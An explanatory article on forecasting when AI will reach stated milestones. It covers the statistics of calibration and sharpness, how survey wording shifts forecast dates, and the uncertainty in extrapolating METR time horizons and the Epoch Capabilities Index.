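# Forecasting AI timelines from trend lines and judgements of task coverage

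## The two kinds of evidence and what calibration means

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will first be able to do some stated thing, such as replace a company's programmers or match the best human experts at nearly all mental work. Forecasters call the stated thing a milestone. Governments, companies and researchers use these forecasts to judge how soon they must be ready, but the forecasts differ by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of the field for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this spread to people using one name for different milestones. That name is usually "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do almost everything a person can. But they also find that people with the same training, looking at the same data, reach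 very different dates. Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret two kinds of evidence: measured trends in what AI can do, and people's judgements of how much work it can already take on.

A careful forecast is a probability distribution, which spreads 100% probability over all the dates when the milestone might be reached. Here is an example, with invented numbers, of a forecast made at the end of 2026.

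| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 (at most 8% in any year) | 29% | 84% |
| 2036–2040 | 6% | 90% |
| After 2040, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, 2028. The median is the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Here it is about halfway through 2030, when the running total passes 50%. Other percentiles work the same way. The forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival by the 10th percentile, the end of 2027, and a 90% chance by the 90th, the end of 2040. The 80% interval runs between those two dates. It starts two and a half years before the median and ends more than ten years after it. Most AI timelines are lopsided in this way because the milestone cannot arrive earlier than today, but there is no limit to how late it can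 arrive.

*Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026) describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI soon. Kokotajlo's milestone was AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord argues that no single number conveys such a forecast to an audience, because nearly everyone told "four years" will hear "between three and five". The same forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that, so a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would probably be wrong.

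Confusing a forecast's mode with its median can mislead readers about how much the forecast has changed. Kokotajlo works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. When the group issued longer timelines at the end of that year, several newspapers compared the scenario's year, which was a mode, with a newer figure that was closer to a median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) compares median with median, showing that Kokotajlo's estimate for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

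### Trend lines and coverage judgements

A trend line is a curve fitted to repeated measurements of AI capability and extended into the future. The measurement might be METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate) or the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This evidence is precise because it has units, dates and error bars, and people can check each other's fits. It is also narrow. METR's best-known series covers mostly software tasks, and the date when the time horizon will reach a given length matters only for what it implies about other questions.

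To get from the curve to a date, a forecaster has to choose the threshold at which the milestone counts as reached. This choice is often close to a guess. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo wonders whether a time horizon of one month, at 80% success, would be enough for AI to take over a leading company's coding, or whether it would take a horizon of 100 years. The second horizon is 1,200 times the first, or a little over ten doublings. Sarma and colleagues give a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and at that pace ten doublings take about six years. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the data and the slope and still differ by about six years. By mid-2026, the AI Futures Project doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding.

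Coverage is the share of a defined set of tasks that AI can do at a stated reliability and cost. A coverage judgement is a person's estimate of that share, made without testing every task. An engineer who estimates that AI could now do 60% of her team's work is drawing on much that no benchmark tests, such as half-specified requests, old code and colleagues who need persuading. This breadth makes her estimate useful, but it also makes it vague. She may be counting tasks or hours, and she may or may not be including the time it takes to check the results.

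Her 60% estimate also doesn't imply a date. If coverage rises by ten percentage points a year (these numbers are also invented), the remaining 40 points take four years; at four points a year, they take ten. Both calculations assume a steady rise, which is doubtful if the hardest tasks come last. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

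One older model shows how much a forecast can depend on the assumed rate of progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, described it in a review whose figures date from 2022. The modellers began with a probability distribution over the fraction of the insights needed for AI that researchers had already found, a judgement much like the engineer's. They then assumed that insights arrive at a constant pace, which they estimated from discoveries since 1945. The median forecast was later than the year 3000. Epoch AI noted that the assumed pace could be too fast if researchers have already made the easy discoveries, or too slow if growing investment speeds up discovery. Its staff gave the model 3% of their total weight.

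Each kind of evidence fills the other's gap fairly well, which is the reason to use both. A trend line gives the speed of progress, and a coverage judgement gives some sense of the distance left. They are hard to combine because the speed is measured in hours of task length and the distance in shares of work, with no agreed way to convert between them.

### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. For forecasts of dates, 80% intervals should contain the true date about 80% of the time, with about 10% of events happening before the interval and 10% after it.

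Sharpness is how narrow a forecast is. It depends only on the forecast, so anyone can measure it on the day of issue, whereas calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. In the standard statistical treatment, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) make this distinction and say a good forecaster should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

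A forecaster can easily be calibrated without being sharp, or the reverse. Gneiting and colleagues simulate a weather forecaster who issues the same forecast every day, based on the long-run climate, and an ideal forecaster who knows the current state of the atmosphere. Over 10,000 simulated days, both are calibrated. But the ideal forecaster's 80% interval is about 2.6 wide in the simulation's units, while the climate forecaster's is about 3.6 and never changes, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today. A pundit who names a single year for every invention and is right one time in ten has the opposite problem. His forecasts are very sharp, but badly calibrated if he claimed to be sure.

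*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns more strongly against vagueness, describing a huge interval that almost always contains the truth as perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. Such an interval is nearly useless, but calling it perfectly calibrated is too generous. An 80% interval that contains the truth every time is miscalibrated, because the forecaster has claimed less confidence than the record supports. Forecasters therefore can't avoid miscalibration by stretching an AI timeline from next year to the end of the century, though doing so may feel safe.

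A set of forecasts can also be well calibrated overall even if every forecast in it is wrong. Gneiting and colleagues borrow an example from Hamill, in which a chief forecaster assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. One student always forecasts too high, another always forecasts too low, and the third gets the centre right but spreads the probability too widely. Their errors nearly cancel, so the pooled record departs from perfect calibration by at most about a third of a percentage point.

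That is awkward for AI timelines, where a forecaster typically cares about one event, the first arrival of a milestone. Suppose it comes in 2027, a year to which the forecaster in the table gave 10%. This would count somewhat against her compared with a rival who gave 40%, but it would not show that her 10% was wrong, because things with a 10% chance do happen. If the milestone still hasn't arrived in 2035, that would not show her forecast was wrong either, because she had allowed for that possibility.

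Waiting for more cases takes decades. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found little he could use. Many forecasts were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991 came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Forecasters rarely attached probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration even where the wording was clear. There was also usually no simple baseline for comparison, which matters because a forecaster can get many answers right by choosing easy questions.

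Forecasters can still be tested on nearer questions. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is one example. Its author made predictions about AI for the year in mid-January, and by early March her forecast of the time horizon on software tasks already looked too low. Feedback within weeks is valuable, and a forecaster who keeps missing in the same direction on one-year questions has reason to shift her ten-year forecasts, though it is unclear how far. Sarma and colleagues warn that skill on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to distant and fuzzy ones, and since no AGI forecasts have resolved, nobody can yet measure how much of it does.

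### Other ways of forecasting AI

Trend lines and coverage judgements are newer than several other forecasting methods. The most familiar of the older methods is to ask experts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but when asked about the full automation of labour, the date was 2116. Sarma and colleagues take the 69-year gap as a sign of how strongly the answer depends on the wording. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool many people's guesses and react faster than surveys. Their questions need checkable resolution rules, which tends to make the milestone narrower and the date earlier.

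Compute-based models estimate how much computing power it would take to train a human-level AI, usually by analogy with the brain, and then project when developers will be able to afford it. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *biological anchors* report, which had a median estimate of around 2050. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than such models assumed. The AI Futures Project notes that a successor to Cotra's model, which originally estimated 2040, gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

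A reference-class forecast ignores the workings of AI altogether and asks how often efforts of this kind succeed. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, treats AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far. The textbook tool is Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* failures and no success, it gives the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials as

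*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

If each year since the field's founding in 1956 counts as one trial, there were 64 failures by 2020, which gives a 16/81, or about 20%, chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036. Davidson rejects this calculation, partly because it implies that the founders had a 50% chance of success in their first year. Using more sensible starting odds and several ways of counting a trial, he reaches a central estimate of 8%, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*. The method suits someone who knows almost nothing about the technology. A forecaster in 2026 has a great deal of direct evidence, which should move the estimate a long way from that 8% starting point.

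In 2022, Epoch AI sorted AI timeline forecasts into those from explicit models and those from people's overall judgement. The weighted median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgements. The people making the judgements were evidently using information that the models lacked, or putting little trust in the models.

### Why forecasters use models they only half believe

The AI Futures Project publishes both kinds of number together. Its model starts from a capability trend and simulates many possible futures to produce the model output. Each author then gives an adjusted forecast, which is what he believes after accounting for what the model omits.

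The AI Futures Project built a model because a forecaster has too many considerations to weigh in their head. A model makes each one explicit so that critics can challenge it, and building one shows which arguments affect the answer most. The group's best guess is also that extrapolating trends has a better track record than intuition alone. But many of the model's inputs are themselves intuitive guesses, and the group expects it to contain undiscovered mistakes.

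Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast is an example of this adjustment. He was forecasting the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. With his inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, partly because the model left out possible shortages of training data, and partly because an earlier model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone and his own later estimate of 2030 had since seemed more accurate. His adjusted 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

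Adjustments can make a forecast earlier as well as later. For AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, Lifland's adjusted median was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy. Sometimes an adjustment changes only the forecast's confidence. In the group's mid-2026 update, Brendan Halstead's results from the model put the chance of the Automated Coder at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

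None of these corrections follows from a formula, so they bring judgement back into the forecast, but readers can see how much difference it makes. Lifland's doubts about his model added about a year and a half to his forecast, and anyone who finds them overdone can subtract it.

Forecasting follows a fixed order. The forecaster defines the milestone, extends a trend line towards it and estimates task coverage, then puts the two on one time scale and combines them. Next, the forecaster makes any corrections suggested by the record of earlier AI forecasts. Finally, the forecaster states the uncertainty and decides in advance what new evidence would change the forecast.

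## Defining the milestone

The wording of a milestone can move a forecast further than new evidence does. The clearest example is the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, in which the forecasts for two milestones were 69 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the survey's results from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

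| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| AI can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

On a plain reading, the two dates should nearly coincide, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and AI that does every task better and more cheaply can also do the tasks in any occupation. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wonders whether the respondents really expect humanity to have such AI and leave it unused for several generations. Slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap, because respondents were instructed to consider only what would be feasible. The gap puzzled Grace and colleagues too. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of a judge or a priest, whom they may want to be human, while "task" makes them think of something a machine could finish.

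New evidence changed the forecasts less than the wording of the question did. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which included the release of ChatGPT, the median date for tasks moved 13 years earlier. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it 69 years later. The median for occupations moved 48 years earlier between the surveys, which is still less than the effect of the wording. The wording mattered much less for the 10% dates, which were only ten years apart.

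Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, either by estimating the chance of arrival by set years or by naming the years that matched set probabilities. Analysts then fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves to produce figures such as 2047. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. Differences of a few years in the medians therefore mean little, but both questions went through the same procedure, so it is an unlikely source of a 69-year gap.

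AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The full title adds "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the move towards earlier dates seems to have continued.

Using one name for two definitions can also hide a change of opinion. Müller and Bostrom's older survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human (the questionnaire is printed in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). Sarma and colleagues give the result as roughly a 50% chance by mid-century. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 is close to that, but its respondents were predicting when AI would beat human workers at everything, which is much harder, so expectations had moved a good deal further than the two dates suggest.

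### Milestones in current use

Newer definitions are more detailed. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question on AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. The AI Futures Project forecasts three milestones of its own: the Automated Coder (AC), the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

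| Milestone | What the AI must do | Human standard |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's AGI | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times human cost, as a commercial product | A professional at the 90th percentile in 2025 |
| AC | A leading AI company's coding | All the company's software engineers |
| SAR | A company's AI research | The world's best researchers, working without AI |
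| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts |

The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median forecast for when this will happen, if it does, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The definitions explain little of this difference, because LEAP's human standard is the lower of the two, although its requirements on cost and commercial release push its date back somewhat. The panel also answered six months earlier, before METR published the estimate of progress inside the AI company Anthropic that most influenced Lifland and colleagues. Most of the remaining difference is probably due to disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

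No trend line directly measures any of the four milestones. For AC, the AI Futures Project extrapolates the time horizon on coding tasks, the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The project gives uplift the most weight because its threshold is easier to guess than the time horizon's, since an AI that could replace all the engineers should speed up coding enormously. For SAR, Lifland and colleagues extrapolate measures such as research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run) and the share of Anthropic's research work at each level of automation. They use a simulation to forecast beyond SAR, because by then AI would be changing the speed of its own development.

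AGI as LEAP defines it is further from any trend line. The panel's median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects it by 2028. Both put AGI about two decades later. If they are right, most of the wait for AGI will come after AI can complete those tasks, and METR's chart is of little use for forecasting that period.

Coverage is easiest to judge for AC and SAR because the work happens inside a few companies that keep records of it. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its AI, Claude, had written more than 90% of the code entering its codebase. Anthropic also estimated that more than 90% of the work was at level three ("collaborates") or higher on a scale from zero (no AI) to five (full autonomy). OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of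 AI effort for each workday of human labour, so AI supplied about 85% of the total effort.

All three figures are high, but a company could report all of them and still be well short of AC. If Claude writes 90% of the code but engineers decide what to build and catch the serious mistakes, Anthropic would be foolish to give up the engineers. Collaboration is even further from SAR, which requires AI that can do the research alone.

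For TED-AI, nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks against which to judge coverage. LEAP's AGI has to meet its threshold in every occupation, so an estimate of average coverage can't show whether AI has reached it. For example, AI might be able to do 97% of non-physical tasks across the economy and still miss the milestone because it can do only 85% of what air traffic controllers do.

It would also be hard to tell when some of these milestones had arrived. AC and SAR depend on what a company would prefer if it had to choose, and no company is likely to test this by dismissing its engineers. SAR also involves a comparison with a hypothetical team of the world's best researchers working without AI tools. Outsiders would have to rely on company statements, or on evaluators such as METR if they gain access. TED-AI is also vaguely defined, since experts could argue for years over whether AI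 that fails at a few kinds of work can do "virtually all" of them.

LEAP avoids this by letting the panel decide. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it exists. This guarantees an answer, but it means that panellists are forecasting when the panel will agree, not when AGI will arrive. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks most of her colleagues won't agree that it exists until 2040 should answer 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute has misdescribed answers to this kind of question before. One of its reports presented them as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. After outside criticism, the institute corrected the report to say that panellists had, on average, expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

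The institute's article also defines AGI in two slightly different ways. Its main definition compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes the milestone as AI that exceeds the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Someone who quotes "AGI by 2050" using the footnote's definition is claiming more than the panel predicted.

### Choosing what counts

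Even with a fixed list of tasks, coverage depends on how the forecaster weights them. Suppose AI can do eight of the ten tasks that make up a hypothetical accounting firm's work. The other two, advising clients and settling disputes, take 40% of the firm's hours, and the partners who do them earn twice as much per hour as everyone else. Coverage is 80% by count, 60% by hours and 43% by wages. If each figure rises by five percentage points a year, coverage reaches 95% in three years by count, seven by hours and more than ten by wages. The task count is the easiest measure to check, but weighting by wages gives a better idea of what the automation is worth.

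The choice of tasks and the required quality can matter as much. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They project that AI will succeed at most such tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030 if recent trends persist. That is twenty years before the LEAP experts' median for AGI. The two forecasts are still compatible, because Mertens and colleagues left out work that isn't text-based and asked only for "minimally sufficient quality", whereas LEAP's definition requires AI to beat a strong professional in every non-physical occupation.

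The milestone also needs to specify a success rate. An AI that succeeds 80% of the time is useful if someone can easily check its work. But if a project takes ten such steps and any uncaught error ruins it, the AI finishes only about 11% of projects. At 99% per step, it finishes about 90%. An AI that reaches a milestone set at 80% is therefore a useful assistant, but perhaps can't yet work unsupervised.

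A cost limit can add years to a forecast. The AI Impacts definitions require AI to be cheaper than human workers, while LEAP allows it to cost five times as much. If the cost of running an AI at a given standard halved every year (again an invented rate), it would take a little over two years to fall from five times human cost to parity. The forecaster also has to decide which costs to include, because computing may cost very little compared with the wages of the person who checks the results.

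AI may be able to do the work well before people use it for that work. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several things people mean by "timelines", including the time until an AI system has particular capabilities, until AI affects the physical world, and until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Evidence about capability bears most directly on the first. A forecast of use must also allow for regulation, trust, and the time firms take to reorganise.

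The forecaster must also say whether unreleased models count. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, many of whom expected leading companies to keep their most capable models for internal use. AC and SAR could therefore arrive without the public seeing the system, while LEAP's definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale. A milestone that counts only public models is easier to verify, but may be met months or years after the capability first exists.

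### Conditional forecasts

Many published dates are conditional. The dates in the 2023 AI Impacts survey assume that science continues without major disruption, and LEAP's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying gives overall chances of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057, about seven years later than the conditional one. This estimate is approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians from separate questions.

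The AI Futures Project had been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention. In August 2026, it acknowledged that its documentation implied they did, while some of its forecasters had assumed there would be no such slowdowns. It decided that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which it considered more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were. The November forecasts similarly assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although Lifland and colleagues argue for a pause in the same article.

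A planner usually needs the unconditional forecast, and can work it out by adding two judgements. Suppose the chance of a milestone by 2030 is 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25% (all invented). The overall chance is then

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

This is difficult because fast progress may itself provoke a slowdown. Futures in which AI progressed too slowly to alarm anyone would then be overrepresented among those in which nobody slows it down, so an ordinary conditional probability would give a later date. The AI Futures Project seems instead to mean how fast AI would develop if nobody intervened, however alarming it became. Putting that figure into the formula would make the overall chance too high.

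A conditional forecast is also harder to score. If governments impose a pause in 2028, a forecast conditional on no pause is neither right nor wrong about what follows.

### A milestone for a worked example

In this invented example, a forecaster at the end of 2026 wants to know when AI will be able to do most routine office work. She defines her milestone as the date when AI can do 95% of a fixed list of 500 computer-based tasks, at 80% reliability and for no more than a human would cost.

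She draws the tasks from ordinary jobs in fields such as accounting, law, software and administration, and writes instructions and a marking guide for each. The list stays fixed even if the jobs change. Every task counts equally, so the threshold is 475 tasks. AI can do a task if its work meets the standard of a competent employee in at least 80% of attempts. The AI's cost, including computing, failed attempts and any human checking, must be no higher than the cost of an employee doing the same task. Only publicly available models count, whether or not any employer uses them. She assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, because the trends she plans to extrapolate come from years without one.

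No existing trend line tracks her list, so she will have to use one that measures something else and choose a threshold on it. Estimating coverage is much easier, since people who know the work can go through the tasks and estimate how many AI can already do. Anyone with the list and a budget can also test whether AI has reached the milestone. Ten attempts per task would be too few, because an AI with a true success rate of 70% would get at least eight right 38% of the time. With 50 attempts, it would score at least 80% only about 8% of the time.

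Her milestone is well short of TED-AI or LEAP's AGI, since it covers just 500 routine tasks and requires only competent work. AI could also meet it while failing completely at 25 of those tasks, which could stop AI from taking over many whole jobs. If those 25 are scattered at random and a typical job uses 20 tasks from the list, AI could do every task in only about 35% of jobs.

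## Extrapolating a trend line and measuring its uncertainty

A trend line needs a measurement that stays meaningful for years while AI improves, and few AI tests last that long. The two measurements forecasters use most are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both have risen steadily enough for a straight line to fit them well, but the date a forecaster gets from the line depends on several choices that can't be made from the data alone.

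### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, first times professionals with about five years' experience, whom it pays to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks and 12 models, and METR later expanded the suite to 228 tasks.

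Each AI then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. AIs succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline. Alexander Barry gives the formula in a March 2026 note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. It can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *β* sets how steeply success falls with length. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). For an invented AI with a 50% horizon of four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour if *β* is 1, but only 15 minutes if *β* is 0.5.

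In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If the line rises by two doublings a year, the doubling time is six months. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. The method doesn't build that in, because, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons.

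shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, is more suspicious, arguing that accuracy on the largest of METR's task sets predicts the trend by itself. There is something in this. Nguyen and Fithian also gave each AI a general ability score with no units, and after rescaling, the scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly. AIs really have been solving harder tasks at a steady rate, then, but expressing their progress in hours may add less information than it seems to.

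A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for two hours or do a professional's two-hour jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

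In March 2026, the leading model was Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its task suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the longest horizon has doubled every four to seven months since Opus 4.6 came out in February, it would now be between 30 and 70 hours, but that range is an extrapolation.

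### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI doesn't need human timings. It uses item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams, which estimates the ability of every candidate and the difficulty of every question together. This puts two AIs on the same scale even if they were given different tests. The drawback, according to Nguyen and Fithian, is that the scores don't correspond to anything outside the index.

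In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. Epoch AI estimated in September that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace it would reach about 202 in two years, but we can't infer from that score what such an AI could do. Even now, a high score doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee.

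Linear growth in the ECI is comparable to exponential growth in the time horizon. In a basic item-response model, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success on a given task by a constant factor. In METR's formula, each doubling of the horizon also multiplies those odds by a constant factor. Some forecasters therefore convert ECI scores into horizons to get past the limits of METR's suite.

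*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the results with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. For the same models at 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Most of this gap could come from the difference between tidy test problems and messy real ones. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across valuable kinds of work. If the gap stayed constant, it would delay the forecast dates without changing the trend's slope.

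Naam's more damaging finding is that the gap widened between June and October 2026, when OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence against several years of data, but it matters for forecasts of office work, because internal company work probably resembles office work more than METR's tasks do.

### Noise in each point

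Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's results with a Bayesian model and found a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. This narrow interval can make the estimate seem more certain than it is, because it assumes that growth is exponential and that METR knows exactly how long the tasks take humans, and it covers only the period of the data Moss used. Uncertainty about the method, the period and the shape of the curve adds to the uncertainty from noise in the data points.

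Noise alone makes the estimates for recent models very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Barry thinks the choice of tasks is the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice of statistical method. About 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length can change a model's estimated horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

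The horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on a few tasks. METR had made some of its tasks public, so developers may have trained on them. When Barry excluded those tasks, the model's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the fall came from excluding RE-Bench, five tasks in optimising machine-learning code, at which Opus 4.6 seems particularly good. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

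The human times are also rough. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where nobody has finished a task, METR uses an expert's estimate, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. Estimates are most common for long tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. In its January 2026 update, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but had measured human times for only five of the 31.

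Analysts disagree about which way this biases the horizons. Barry expects the longest tasks to include many overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and suggests a correction might lower the leading horizons by about 30%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, because METR's average includes only people who succeeded.

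Such errors matter less for the doubling time. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the trend line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of five months it would shift a forecast by six months.

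If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the chart would understate the true growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias without more data from METR.

### The fitting method

Barry edited Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved its record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The logistic formula gives failure on a trivial task a probability near zero, so a few such failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Barry also tried about ten other reasonable fitting methods. For Opus 4.6, the resulting horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%.

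Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Their more flexible model predicted results on unseen tasks better by all 12 of their measures. They also found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates are close to METR's for the strongest AIs and differ mostly for models from the GPT-4 era, some of whose apparent progress may have come from moving through the 2-to-30-minute range, where difficulty barely changes.

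The method matters more at 80% success. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so an AI may have an 80% chance on an average one-hour task but a much lower average success rate across all one-hour tasks, because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. Moss calls the first measure "typical" and the second "marginal", and argues that METR overstates the 80% horizon by roughly a factor of ten. METR gave one model an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, while Moss's marginal estimate was about five minutes.

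METR staff replied that their method is already closer to the marginal version, and Moss accepted that their method doesn't compute the typical version. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, perhaps because the model handled estimated task lengths separately. Two competent analyses of nearly the same data differ by a factor of about 20. Moss says the choice between the marginal and typical versions changes dates by no more than about a year, but in his exponential model the marginal version reaches a one-month horizon 20 months later than the typical version.

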